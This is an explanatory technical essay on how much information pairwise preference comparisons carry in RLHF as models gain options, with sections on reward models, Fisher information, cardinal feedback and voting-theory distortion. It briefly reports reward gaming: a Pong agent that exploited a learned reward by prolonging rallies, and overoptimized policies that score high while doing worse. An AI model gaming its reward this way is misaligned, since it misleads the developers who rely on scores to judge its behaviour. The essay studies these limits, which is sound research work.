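# Why comparative feedback may carry less information as models gain more behavioral options

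## What comparative feedback is and what the question asks

Comparative feedback is a judgment that one option is better than another, with no measure of how much better. Developers of language models collect many such judgments by having a person, or a second model standing in for a person, read two answers to the same request and pick one. They then use these choices in training as evidence of what people want. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places RLHF within post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Post-training also includes practice on written example answers and rewards for results that a program can check, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Comparisons matter most for judging what no program can check, such as tone,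 helpfulness, or the quality of a long report.

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, however many other answers the model could have written. The range of things models can do keeps growing, so there may be a widening gap between what comparisons convey and the true objective, meaning whatever the developers want training to maximize. That objective might be one judge's utility (a number for how good an option is to that person) or the average utility of many people. This idea may well be right, but it is too vague to check as it stands, because "more options" covers several different changes in a model and the gap has several different causes.

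### From a judgment to a trained model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the modern form of the method on simulated robots and Atari games. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Training recipes have become much more elaborate since then, but theirs is still the clearest example of the steps.

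About 40 contractors looked at prompts (requests to the model) and ranked between four and nine outputs for each. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so ranking is an efficient way to collect them. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The disagreements presumably come partly from carelessness and partly from real differences in taste, and it is impossible to tell which from a single recorded pick.

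The winning answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and as Lambert points out, every answer in the set may be wrong. Labelers often rate how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five-point or eight-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers have then commonly reduced these ratings to a plain win or loss before training. The judge can also be an AI. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes constitutional AI, in which a language model compares two outputs using written principles. Outsiders do not know how developers of the newest models divide the judging between people and AI.

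Next comes the reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, the score r. Developers fit it to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. It predicts that A wins half the time when the scores are equal, about 73% of the time when A leads by 1, and about 95% when A leads by 3. Chess ratings predict how often one player beats another from the difference in their points in much the same way. Fitting means adjusting the network to make people's actual picks as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only score differences, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point by hand,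 at the average score of human-written answers.

The last step trains the language model itself. In this setting researchers call the model a policy: a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. Training raises the probability of outputs that score well. Left alone it would go on doing so indefinitely, so developers hold the policy near a reference policy, usually the same model as it stood before this stage. They measure the separation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a policy π and a reference policy π_ref is

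KL = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

summed over all outputs y. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time. A trained policy that gives one of them 90% of the time has a KL divergence of about 0.37, and one that gives it always has 0.69. Making certain an answer that the reference policy gives once in a thousand tries costs 6.9. An answer to which the reference policy assigns no probability at all is out of reach at any finite price. (KL divergence is not a true distance, since swapping the two policies changes the number, but people in the field often call it one.)

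The complete objective is then the average score minus a constant λ times the KL divergence. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use some version of this penalty. Theorists often replace it with a cap, which allows any policy within a KL divergence of K from the reference policy. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use the cap and show that it is equivalent to the penalty. Another variant, direct preference optimization, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and in their analysis it is equivalent to RLHF.

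Real pipelines have become more elaborate. Several of the 2026 recipes that Lambert surveys rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train a set of specialist models, then distill them into a single model. Comparative feedback is one part of how such a model is trained, so a finding about it may not describe the model as a whole.

### Same ranking, different utilities

A comparison is an ordinal judgment, which only ranks the options. A cardinal judgment also measures how much better one option is than another, on a scale whose units can be added up and traded against each other. Two judges can agree on every comparison but disagree about how much better one option is.

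Suppose a model can summarize a contract in three ways. Summary A is complete and well written, B is complete but clumsy, and C is well written but omits a penalty clause. Ana is about to sign the contract. Ben wants a passage to read aloud at a meeting, so a clumsy summary is nearly as useless to him as one that omits a clause.

| Summary | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: complete, well written | 1.0 | 1.0 |
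| B: complete, clumsy | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| C: omits the penalty clause | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Ana and Ben both rank A over B over C, so if neither makes a mistake, they give identical answers to every possible comparison. Suppose one policy always produces B, and another produces A half the time and C half the time. Ana should prefer the first policy (0.9 against an average of 0.5), while Ben should prefer the second (an average of 0.5 against 0.2). We can't learn this difference from their comparisons of single summaries.

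The lottery example applies to training because a policy is a set of probabilities, and training shifts them across thousands of prompts at once. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes the same problem across different prompts. Removing a dangerous error from a medical answer counts as one win, and so does tidying the style of a harmless answer. If training can make only one of these improvements, the win counts give no basis for choosing between them.

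Money has been suggested as a cardinal scale. If a labeler would pay $5 for one improvement and $1 for another, the first is worth five times as much as the second, assuming utility rises in proportion to money. Star ratings are harder to treat as cardinal, because five stars may not be five times as good as one, and the step from one to two may not be the same size as the step from four to five.

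Real judges sometimes make mistakes, and the Bradley–Terry model can describe those mistakes in addition to a network's scores. The probability that a judge picks A over B is then the logistic function of β · (u(A) − u(B)), where u is the judge's utility and β is choice sharpness, or how reliably the judge picks the better option. With β = 5, Ana, who barely minds the difference between A and B, would pick A about 62% of the time, while Ben, who minds it much more, would pick A about 98% of the time. The errors therefore carry some of the cardinal information that a perfectly consistent ranking leaves out.

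How much that helps in practice depends on whether people err in this pattern and whether anyone asks them about the same pair often enough to see it. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a judge answers at random, because they thought people make some mistakes however large the difference. Whitfill and Slocum observe that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison per pair.

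### Four kinds of growth in options

The most literal meaning of "more options" is a larger number of them, m, but for a language model it is not obvious what to count. Conitzer and colleagues list several candidates, including the handful of responses a judge sees, all possible responses to a prompt, and probability distributions over responses. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) let m be the number of capabilities, meaning ways of turning a query into a response. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of these capabilities, and post-training as learning which one to use for which query. A theorem in which the loss depends on m can therefore mean different things depending on what the options are.

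The number of options, m, and the spread of their utilities can grow independently. A model that learns a hundred new phrasings of the same correct answer has a larger m but the same spread. Learning to write working software, or to delete someone's files, may add only one or two options but greatly widen the gap in utility between the model's best and worst behavior. This widening is easy to overlook because many papers fix utilities between 0 and 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, only the product of β and the utility difference affects choices. So if the real spread doubles and judges stay equally discerning per unit of utility, rescaling utilities to the 0–1 range is equivalent to doubling β.

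Stronger optimization moves the policy further from the reference policy without changing the list of possible outputs. In the capped version, this means a larger K. Answers that were too rare to justify the added KL divergence become reachable, so the policy in effect has more to choose from even though the underlying model has learned nothing new. K is a convenient but imperfect measure here. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, caution against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods, since a policy can move far in directions unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behavior.

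In the standard RLHF set-up, the model writes one text response to a prompt, and that response does not determine the next prompt. But when an agent runs commands, sends messages or spends money, each action changes the situation in which it takes the next one. Ten available actions at each of twenty steps make 10^20 possible sequences. Many of these lead to the same outcome, so the relevant number is how many different outcomes the agent can bring about in the world. A judge who compares two transcripts may not be able to tell what their outcomes were.

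A more capable model will often show all four kinds of growth at once, which is probably why people conflate them. But they can occur separately. For example, a developer can raise K without changing the model's abilities, or give an old model access to a computer.

### Three gaps

An identification gap, in the statistical sense, is whatever would remain unknown about the true objective even if judges never made mistakes and answered unlimited questions. Ana and Ben are an example. Zhao and colleagues isolate this gap by letting the training procedure request unlimited, noiseless comparisons as it runs. Closing the gap requires a different kind of data or an extra assumption, because more data of the same kind cannot help. Much of the theory measures the gap by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility actually obtained.

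The sampling gap is the uncertainty that remains because the number of comparisons is finite. Ten options make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500, while Ouyang and colleagues had reward-model data on about 33,000 prompts, each with at most nine outputs. A reward model does not need data on every pair, since it generalizes from the outputs in its training data to similar ones. But its scores are most uncertain for outputs unlike those the judges compared, and a model that acquires new abilities produces more of these. This is one reason why, as Lambert explains, developers try to collect comparisons on outputs from the model they are currently training or a closely related one.

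The optimization gap appears when training acts on the scores. A reward model could be nearly right on average and still be badly wrong about a few outputs. Training moves probability toward the highest-scoring outputs, which include both excellent outputs and ones the reward model scores too highly. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this in Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the learned reward captured just part of the goal, and the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless rallies. Overoptimization is the stage at which a higher score goes with a worse result on the true objective.

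Four kinds of growth and three gaps make twelve pairings, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all of them. Raising K leaves the comparisons unchanged, so it cannot change what they reveal, but it can change how much harm the missing information does. A wider spread makes a wrong choice more harmful. It might also make judges more reliable, if large differences are easier to see than small ones, so the sampling gap could narrow while the stakes rise. Adding options that closely resemble old ones may barely reduce a reward model's accuracy, while adding the same number of unfamiliar ones may reduce it a lot. A proof about m with perfect judges does not establish what happens when a developer trains for longer against a fixed reward model, nor does an experiment on longer training establish what unlimited comparisons could have revealed.

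## What a comparison leaves out, even with a single judge

Disagreement between people makes preference learning harder, but comparisons leave out a good deal of information even when one person with stable tastes does all the judging. Each comparison has only a few possible answers, and it doesn't measure how much better one option is than the other.

### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A comparison has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit, and less if one result was more likely than the other.

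That limit is fixed, but the amount there is to learn grows with the number of options. Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and identifying one ranking takes about 22 bits. For a thousand options, it takes about 8,500. A judge who compared all 499,500 pairs would give mostly redundant answers, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Merge sort, a standard procedure in which each comparison depends on earlier answers, ranks a thousand options with at most 8,977 comparisons, which is close to the minimum.

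For training, finding the best option matters more than ranking them all. Finding the best of m options takes m − 1 error-free comparisons, since every other option has to lose at least once and each comparison produces one loser. For a thousand options that means 999 comparisons, even though identifying the winner takes only about 10 bits, which a judge who already knew the winner could convey in ten yes-or-no answers.

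These counts assume that the options have nothing in common, which is a weakness in the counting argument. Suppose a judge's utility is a weighted sum of ten known features, such as accuracy and length, and only the weights are unknown. Each pair of options then divides the space of possible weights with a flat cut, and each resulting piece corresponds to one ranking. For a thousand options, the standard formula gives at most about 2^153 pieces, so about 153 bits are enough to identify the whole ranking. Another hundred options of the same kind add only two or three bits. An option with a feature that nobody has judged before can add more, because it brings a new unknown weight.

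*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves a more general result. If a developer has to tell apart N equally likely utility functions, every method will often fail unless the answers together supply information on the order of log N. Adding options increases the information required only by raising N.

How much a developer loses by missing the best option also matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a model in which the utilities of responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that M comparisons can raise average utility by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all responses that could serve as answers to a given prompt. With p = 1, a thousand comparisons can raise it by at most 3.9σ and a million by at most 5.4σ. The bound is the same for error-free and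 noisy judges, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and the best draw from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. To show that the bound is nearly tight, they compare every pair among about √(2M) responses and choose from those.

So additional comparisons help little in this model, but the developer isn't missing much either. On average, the best of ten draws lies 1.5σ above the mean, and the best of a thousand only 3.2σ. The developer would be missing more if utilities had heavier tails than a bell curve, for instance if one response in ten thousand were a disaster.

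### What one answer reveals about the size of a gap

Let g be the scaled gap between two options, β · (u(A) − u(B)), so that a Bradley–Terry judge picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−g). Statisticians measure how well one observation pins down an unknown number by its Fisher information. To compute it, take the slope of the log-probability of each possible observation with respect to the unknown number, square it, and average over the observations. If the judge picks A, the slope is 1 − p. If the judge picks B, it is −p. Hence

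I(g) = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

With n independent answers about the same pair, the best estimate of g has a standard error of roughly 1/√(n · I(g)).

| Scaled gap g | Judge picks the better option | Information per answer | Answers for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 88,000 |

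When the gap is large, nearly all the information about its size comes from the rare upsets. About four upsets occur in 600 answers at a gap of 5, and about four in 88,000 answers at a gap of 10. The approximation is rough with so few upsets, but the orders of magnitude hold. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which uses Fisher information to choose which pairs to show a judge, likens an uninformative comparison to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner.

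A judge who makes no errors never prefers the worse option, so no number of repetitions reveals the size of the gap. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that unlimited answers from a Bradley–Terry judge contain cardinal information, while unlimited noiseless answers contain only the order. A judge can therefore be too accurate for measuring the gap. For a fixed difference in utility, the information per answer is β²p(1 − p), which is largest when g is about 2.4, meaning that the judge errs about one time in twelve.

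*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that if the judge sees everything that happens and errs in exactly this pattern, unlimited comparisons determine every difference in total reward, and therefore the best policy. They still don't determine the reward's zero point. That is harmless for single responses, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that it can lead to a badly wrong policy in a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal. If the true reward is −1 for every step, the agent should finish quickly. Adding 2 to every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but the reward is now +1 per step, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

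### Large differences that judges miss

In the table, β is a fixed property of the judge. Xing lets it vary between comparisons to represent how much of the relevant difference the judge notices. A pair can then be hard because the answers are about equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that takes effort to find. In both cases the judge's choices split nearly 50–50, and a Bradley–Terry reward model treats the split as a small gap in quality.

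The number of answers needed to establish even the direction of a preference depends on the product of β and the utility difference δ. By Xing's bound, a developer who wants an error rate of at most 5% needs at least 324 answers when the product is 0.1. The judge's answers can't show whether the product is small because δ is trivial or because δ is large and the judge barely sees it. The second case seems to me the most worrying version of the problem for capable models, because I would expect fluent responses with subtle errors to become more common as models improve.

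Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking from answers that are mostly right. In one of Xing's examples, the true order is A, B, C. The judge picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because C's faults are easy to see beside B. The majority is right for every pair, but B wins more comparisons in total than A, so the fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank B first. More answers of the same kind will not correct this.

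Xing looked for signs of such inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning no single set of scores could reproduce it. Sampling noise alone would be expected to produce 2.5% (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, around 0.0013 bits per comparison, and pooling votes from different people and prompts could have caused it even if no voter's attention lapsed.

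### The cost of a wide range

A wider spread of utilities pushes more pairs into the bottom rows of the table. Theorists usually describe the spread by R_max, the difference between the highest and lowest scaled utility. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why R_max has appeared in an exponent. A learner estimates win probabilities from data, then converts them into utilities, which means dividing by the slope of the logistic curve. That slope is again p(1 − p), and at a gap of R_max it is about e^−R_max, so a small error in a probability can become a much larger error in a utility. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) puts the multiplier above 22,000 when utilities run from −5 to 5.

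Suppose a developer compares two good answers, A and B, only with a poor answer, C. A leads C by 10, and B leads C by 7. C will beat B about once in 1,100 tries and beat A about once in 22,000, so the developer needs thousands of comparisons to learn that A is better than B. If the judge compares A and B directly, A wins 95% of the time.

Chen and colleagues use this observation to design an algorithm for online RLHF, in which developers collect new comparisons as training proceeds. Earlier guarantees for online RLHF grew exponentially with R_max, and some researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable. The new algorithm trains a policy to beat a fixed opponent, makes the result the next opponent, and repeats this about R_max times. Each round raises utility by at least a constant amount, until the opponent is good enough that comparisons with it fall on the steep part of the curve.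 The bound on the number of comparisons then grows with the seventh power of R_max instead of exponentially, though doubling R_max still multiplies it by 128. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry choices, and its main version also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features.

The experiments fit the explanation, although the gains are modest. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge. On held-out prompts, their method reached a win rate of 73.3%, against 72.4% for a standard online version of direct preference optimization (DPO). A separate test varied only the opponent. When both answers in each comparison came from the current model, the trained model beat the initial model 91.2% of the time. When one answer always came from the initial model, the win rate was 89.4%, and the rewards of the trained model's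 outputs hardly changed between the second and third rounds, because the model already beat this weak opponent reliably and learned little from further wins.

*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) traces much of the exponential factor to proofs that assume the flattest possible slope for every pair, rather than to comparisons themselves. (A dueling bandit is a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees which one wins.) Proofs that use the slope at the pairs actually compared can give better bounds. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid the worst of the factor by measuring performance by win probability, but their confidence intervals for utility gaps still contain a factor that can grow like e^S, where S is the largest gap allowed. For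 comparisons that a developer did not choose, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, also find that the error grows exponentially, but this growth becomes polynomial when the learner knows how long each choice took.

Extra options can sometimes make measurement easier, judging by the formula for Fisher information. Measuring a gap of 10 directly to a standard error of 0.5 takes about 88,000 comparisons. If four other options lie between the two, spaced evenly at gaps of 2, a developer can measure the five steps separately and add them up. Reaching the same precision this way takes about 190 comparisons per step, or 950 in all. A model whose abilities improve gradually may therefore provide the intermediate options this method needs, but if a model suddenly becomes able to do something far worse than anything it did before, there are no options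 within that large gap.

### Trade-offs between prompts

The size of a gap matters when training can make one improvement only by giving up another. It doesn't matter when the only task is to pick the better of two answers, which a single comparison will almost always do correctly at a gap of 10.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparing responses to the same prompt cannot settle such trade-offs, even if the comparisons are error-free and a developer collects any number of them. Suppose two models differ on just two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to a medical question, and model 2 gives the better response to a request for a poem. Two developers agree on which responses are better but weigh the prompts differently, so one prefers model 1 overall and the other prefers model 2. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm that uses only those data must give both developers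 the same model, and one of them will get the model they like less.

Counting the prompts each model wins doesn't show how much each win matters. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model makes small improvements on two prompts, each worth 0.2 units of utility, while another removes an error worth 100 units on a third. The first model wins by two prompts to one. To check whether such tradeoffs really occur in training, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

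The theorem applies to error-free labels, so a Bradley–Terry judge, who sometimes errs, may offer a way around it. If the judge has the same β on every prompt and answers each question many times, the gaps on different prompts come out in the same units and the developer can add them. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that this works. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both win rates are close to 100%, although the stakes are very different. Xing's results also show that if β can vary from pair to pair, any utilities that agree with the majority choices can fit the observed win rates perfectly, given suitable values of β. Adding the gaps across prompts therefore depends on an assumption about attention that cannot be checked from the comparisons alone.

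As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better of two responses instead of the worse one. The responses were to prompts from Chatbot Arena and from a dataset published by Anthropic. The labelers made over 25,000 judgments and reported that each took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. Some labelers valued improvements relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars, and on a small set of shared examples the labelers' judgments agreed only about 67% of the time.

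Whitfill and Slocum also present the distribution of these amounts as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, because it is more peaked than a logistic curve. I don't find this convincing, because the logistic assumption concerns a judge's errors on one pair and doesn't restrict how gaps are distributed across pairs. Their comparison of predictions is more useful. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. This shows that the amounts contain a learnable signal, though one would hope for this result when only the first model was trained on the target being predicted.

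They then ran three experiments with a cardinal version of DPO, which fits the stated amounts instead of wins and losses. The most direct one used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to say which model was better overall. Across 401 cases, the cardinal method favored the labeler's choice 90.3% of the time and ordinary DPO 83.3%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where the cardinal method was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. Ties count as right for both. So plain comparisons were usually enough, but they did badly when intensity affected the result. I'm cautious about the size of the effect because the same labelers supplied the amounts and the overall verdicts, and because Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot before expanding the one that looked promising.

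Their simulated experiment replaced people with a reward model. Both methods trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but the cardinal method received the exact difference between two scores, while ordinary DPO received only the sign of that difference. The cardinal method improved average reward 50% more than DPO did, and it was further ahead after 2,000 training steps than DPO was after 14,000. This is close to a best case for cardinal feedback, because real people make errors when they report utility differences.

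With the human amounts, the results were much weaker. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that counts wins against GPT-4, the cardinal model won 5.9% of the time and the DPO model 3.8%. On held-out pairs, the cardinal method identified the preferred response 51.6% of the time and DPO 51.1%, both barely better than guessing. The cardinal method did better when pairs were weighted by the stated amounts (56.7% against 52.8%) and worse on differences of style (55.6% against 66.7%), as one would expect if it gave priority to the important cases. But Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for these figures, and the results varied widely with the strength of the KL penalty. The cardinal method's 51.6% became 65% under a weaker penalty and 34% under a stronger one. The theorem doesn't depend on these experiments, but how much it matters in practice remains uncertain, particularly for models far more capable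 than a 7-billion-parameter one.

### When greater capability removes the trade-off

Each of the two models in the proof does well on one prompt and badly on the other, but a more capable model might do well on both. The argument that follows is a derivation from the definitions, not a published result.

Let w_x be the unknown weight of prompt x, and let u_x(y) be the utility of response y to that prompt. The developer wants the policy with the largest total Σ w_x · u_x(y_x), where y_x is the response the policy gives to prompt x. Suppose some achievable policy gives the top-ranked response to every prompt. It maximizes each term of the sum, so it maximizes the sum for any positive weights. The rankings are then enough to identify this policy, and the two developers who disagreed about the models in the proof would both want this policy.

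Greater capability makes this situation more likely when training has to stay close to the reference policy. Suppose the KL divergence, averaged over prompts, is capped at K = 1. If the reference policy gives the best response once in a thousand tries, making that response certain takes a divergence of 6.9 per prompt, so the developer has to choose how to divide the allowed divergence among prompts. If a better reference policy already gives the best response half the time, it takes only 0.69, and every prompt can have its best response. Comparisons convey no more information than before, but the developer no longer needs what they leave out. Greater capability or a larger K can therefore help with this particular gap.

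This effect has limits. Someone still has to find the best response to each prompt, which takes more comparisons as m grows, and the judge has to recognize that response. Users will probably also bring harder requests to a better model, including some it can't yet answer well, and those requests will involve trade-offs again. An agent with a fixed budget of money or computing time faces trade-offs however capable it is, because what it spends on one task it can't spend on another.

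### Actions with uncertain outcomes

Capability also doesn't remove the problem when the model cannot know what its action will lead to. Suppose many people send the same question about a toxic chemical, and one in a thousand intends to poison someone. The model may be able to write either a helpful answer or a polite refusal, but it has to treat all the senders alike, so it cannot refuse only those who intend harm.

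Knox and colleagues give the simplest version of this problem. An agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0, or a risky action that is equally likely to end in a loss of 10 or a win. If the win is worth more than 0, a judge who compares outcomes will rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss. But the risky action is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. An error-free judge therefore gives the same answers when the win is 11 and the agent should gamble as when the win is 9 and it should not.

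A developer needs much more cardinal information to choose well when a disaster is rare. Suppose answering the chemical question is worth 1 unit of utility to each honest user. Refusing is better if a poisoning does more than 999 units of harm, and answering is better if it does less. If one unit corresponds to a scaled gap of 1, a Bradley–Terry judge who compares a poisoning with an ordinary refusal will choose the poisoning with a probability of around e^−999. No feasible number of such comparisons could distinguish a harm of 500 units from one of 2,000, although the developer should answer in the first case and refuse in the second.

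Comparisons can supply the missing scale if the judge compares risky options instead of guaranteed outcomes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that preferences between lotteries over outcomes determine total reward up to its zero point and unit, which is enough for choosing under uncertainty. Knox and colleagues similarly propose modeling people who judge agents as preferring the better decision, even when luck gives it a worse result. In their example, such a judge would approve of the gamble when the win is 11 and disapprove when it is 9, whether the agent won or lost. But this assumes that the judge can tell a good decision from a bad one, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less true where the judge has less expertise. For the chemical question, the judge would need to know roughly what share of the people asking are poisoners.

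## How the loss grows with the number of options when many people's rankings are combined

A developer who trains one model for many people has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. People's rankings don't show how large those gains and losses are, even when every ranking is complete and free of errors. *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) introduced a measure of how much welfare can be lost as a result, and researchers in voting theory have since worked out how the loss depends on the number of options. In this theory voters rank candidates, but it also applies when labelers rank a model's possible responses to a prompt.

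### Distortion

Suppose n people each have a utility u_i(a) ≥ 0 for every option a, and each reports only the ranking that these utilities produce. A voting rule f turns the n rankings into a choice. A deterministic rule returns one option, and a randomized rule returns a probability for each. The welfare W(a) of an option is the sum of everyone's utility for it. The distortion of the rule is then

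distortion(f) = max [ W(best option) / W(f's choice) ]

where the maximum runs over all utilities people might have. For a randomized rule, the denominator is expected welfare. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best option, and a distortion of 10 means that in the worst case it gets a tenth of the welfare that was available.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) begins with a split vote. Of 100 people, 50 prefer response A and 50 prefer response B. The rankings don't favor either response, so a deterministic rule might as well pick A. But the people who prefer A may hardly care, with a utility of about 0.5 for each response, while the others have a utility of 1 for B and 0 for A. B's total welfare is then about 75, three times A's 25. If the rule had picked B, the loss would be the same with the utilities for A and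 B swapped.

Tossing a coin gives an expected welfare of 50 and a loss of only 1.5. Results about randomized rules are relevant to language models because a model samples its responses and so can randomize in the same way. Training that puts nearly all the probability on one response removes the protection that randomizing provides.

In the example, each person's utilities add up to 1, as theorists usually assume. Some such restriction is necessary, because doubling all of one person's utilities leaves that person's ranking unchanged. Without a restriction, no deterministic rule has finite distortion. With many voters, the best randomized rule would then ignore the votes and pick an option uniformly at random, as Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) point out in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*. Making everyone's utilities add up to the same total counts people equally, though some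 may have more at stake than others.

### Why a deterministic rule can lose a factor of order m²

Plurality picks the option that the most people rank first. With n people and m options, the winner must be the favorite of at least n/m people. Each person's utilities sum to 1 across the m options, so their favorite is worth at least 1/m to them. The winner's welfare is therefore at least n/m². No option can have a welfare above n, so plurality's distortion is at most m².

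No deterministic rule improves on this by more than a constant factor, so theorists say that the best distortion is "of order m²". The survey's proof uses a set of rankings, illustrated here with ten options and 800 people. Eight of the options are front-runners, each ranked first by 100 people. The other two, Y and Z, are runners-up. The supporters of four front-runners all rank Y second, and the supporters of the other four all rank Z second.

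A rule that picks Y can pick an option that is worth nothing to anyone. This happens if the people who rank Y second care only about their favorites, and each of the others divides their utility equally between their favorite and Z. Z then has a welfare of 200. By symmetry, a rule that picks Z can do just as badly.

So the rule should pick a front-runner, X. Suppose X's 100 supporters rank Y second. They may be indifferent between all ten options, which adds 10 to each option's welfare. Everyone else who ranks Y second may care only about their own favorite. The 400 people who rank Z second may value it as much as their favorite, at 0.5 each. X then has a welfare of 10 and Z has a welfare of 210, so the rule loses a factor of 21. For general m, the same construction loses a factor of at least m(m − 2)/4. One factor of m arises because the winner has few supporters, and the other because those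 supporters may be lukewarm.

Using more of each ranking can make the worst case worse. With m options, the Borda rule gives an option m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on. Suppose half the people rank four options A, B, C, D and the other half rank them D, B, C, A. B averages 2 points per person, A and D average 1.5, and C averages 1, so B wins. But if everyone cares only about their favorite, B's welfare is zero while A's and D's are positive, which makes Borda's distortion unbounded.

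This matters for reward models because an option's Borda points equal the number of pairwise comparisons it wins. If a developer compares every pair equally often and fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results, the scores rank the options by total wins. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, note the awkward result that plurality, which ignores most of each ranking, has distortion that grows with the number of options at the lowest possible rate, while more attractive rules such as Borda have unbounded distortion. They also show that random errors in people's choices change these results.

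### How randomizing reduces the loss to order √m

*Optimal Social Choice Functions*, by Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, proves that every randomized rule can lose a factor of order √m in welfare, where m is the number of options. Take 100 options and 1,000 people in ten equal groups, each of which ranks a different option first. Any rule must choose at least one of these ten options with a probability of 10% or less. Suppose the group that ranks this option first cares about nothing else, and the other 900 people are indifferent between all the options. If each person's utilities sum to 1, this option has a welfare of 100 + 9 = 109, and every other option has a welfare of 9. The rule's expected welfare is then at most 0.1 × 109 + 0.9 × 9 = 19, so the best option's welfare is at least 5.7 times what the rule achieves on average.

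They also describe a simple rule that comes close to this limit. Half the time it picks an option uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks with probability proportional to a score that gives an option 1/k points whenever someone ranks it in position k. Someone who ranks an option in position k values it at no more than 1/k, because each of the k − 1 options above it is worth at least as much to them and their values sum to 1. An option's score is therefore an upper limit on its welfare. The rule has a good chance of picking an option with a high score, and passing over one with a low score can't lose much welfare. The rule's distortion is at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)).

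Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024) removed the logarithm in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*. Their rule uses a lottery to draw a committee of about √m options. The lottery ensures that, for any option c, on average at most n/√m of the n people prefer c to every committee member. Half the time the rule picks a random committee member, and otherwise it picks a random option from all m options.

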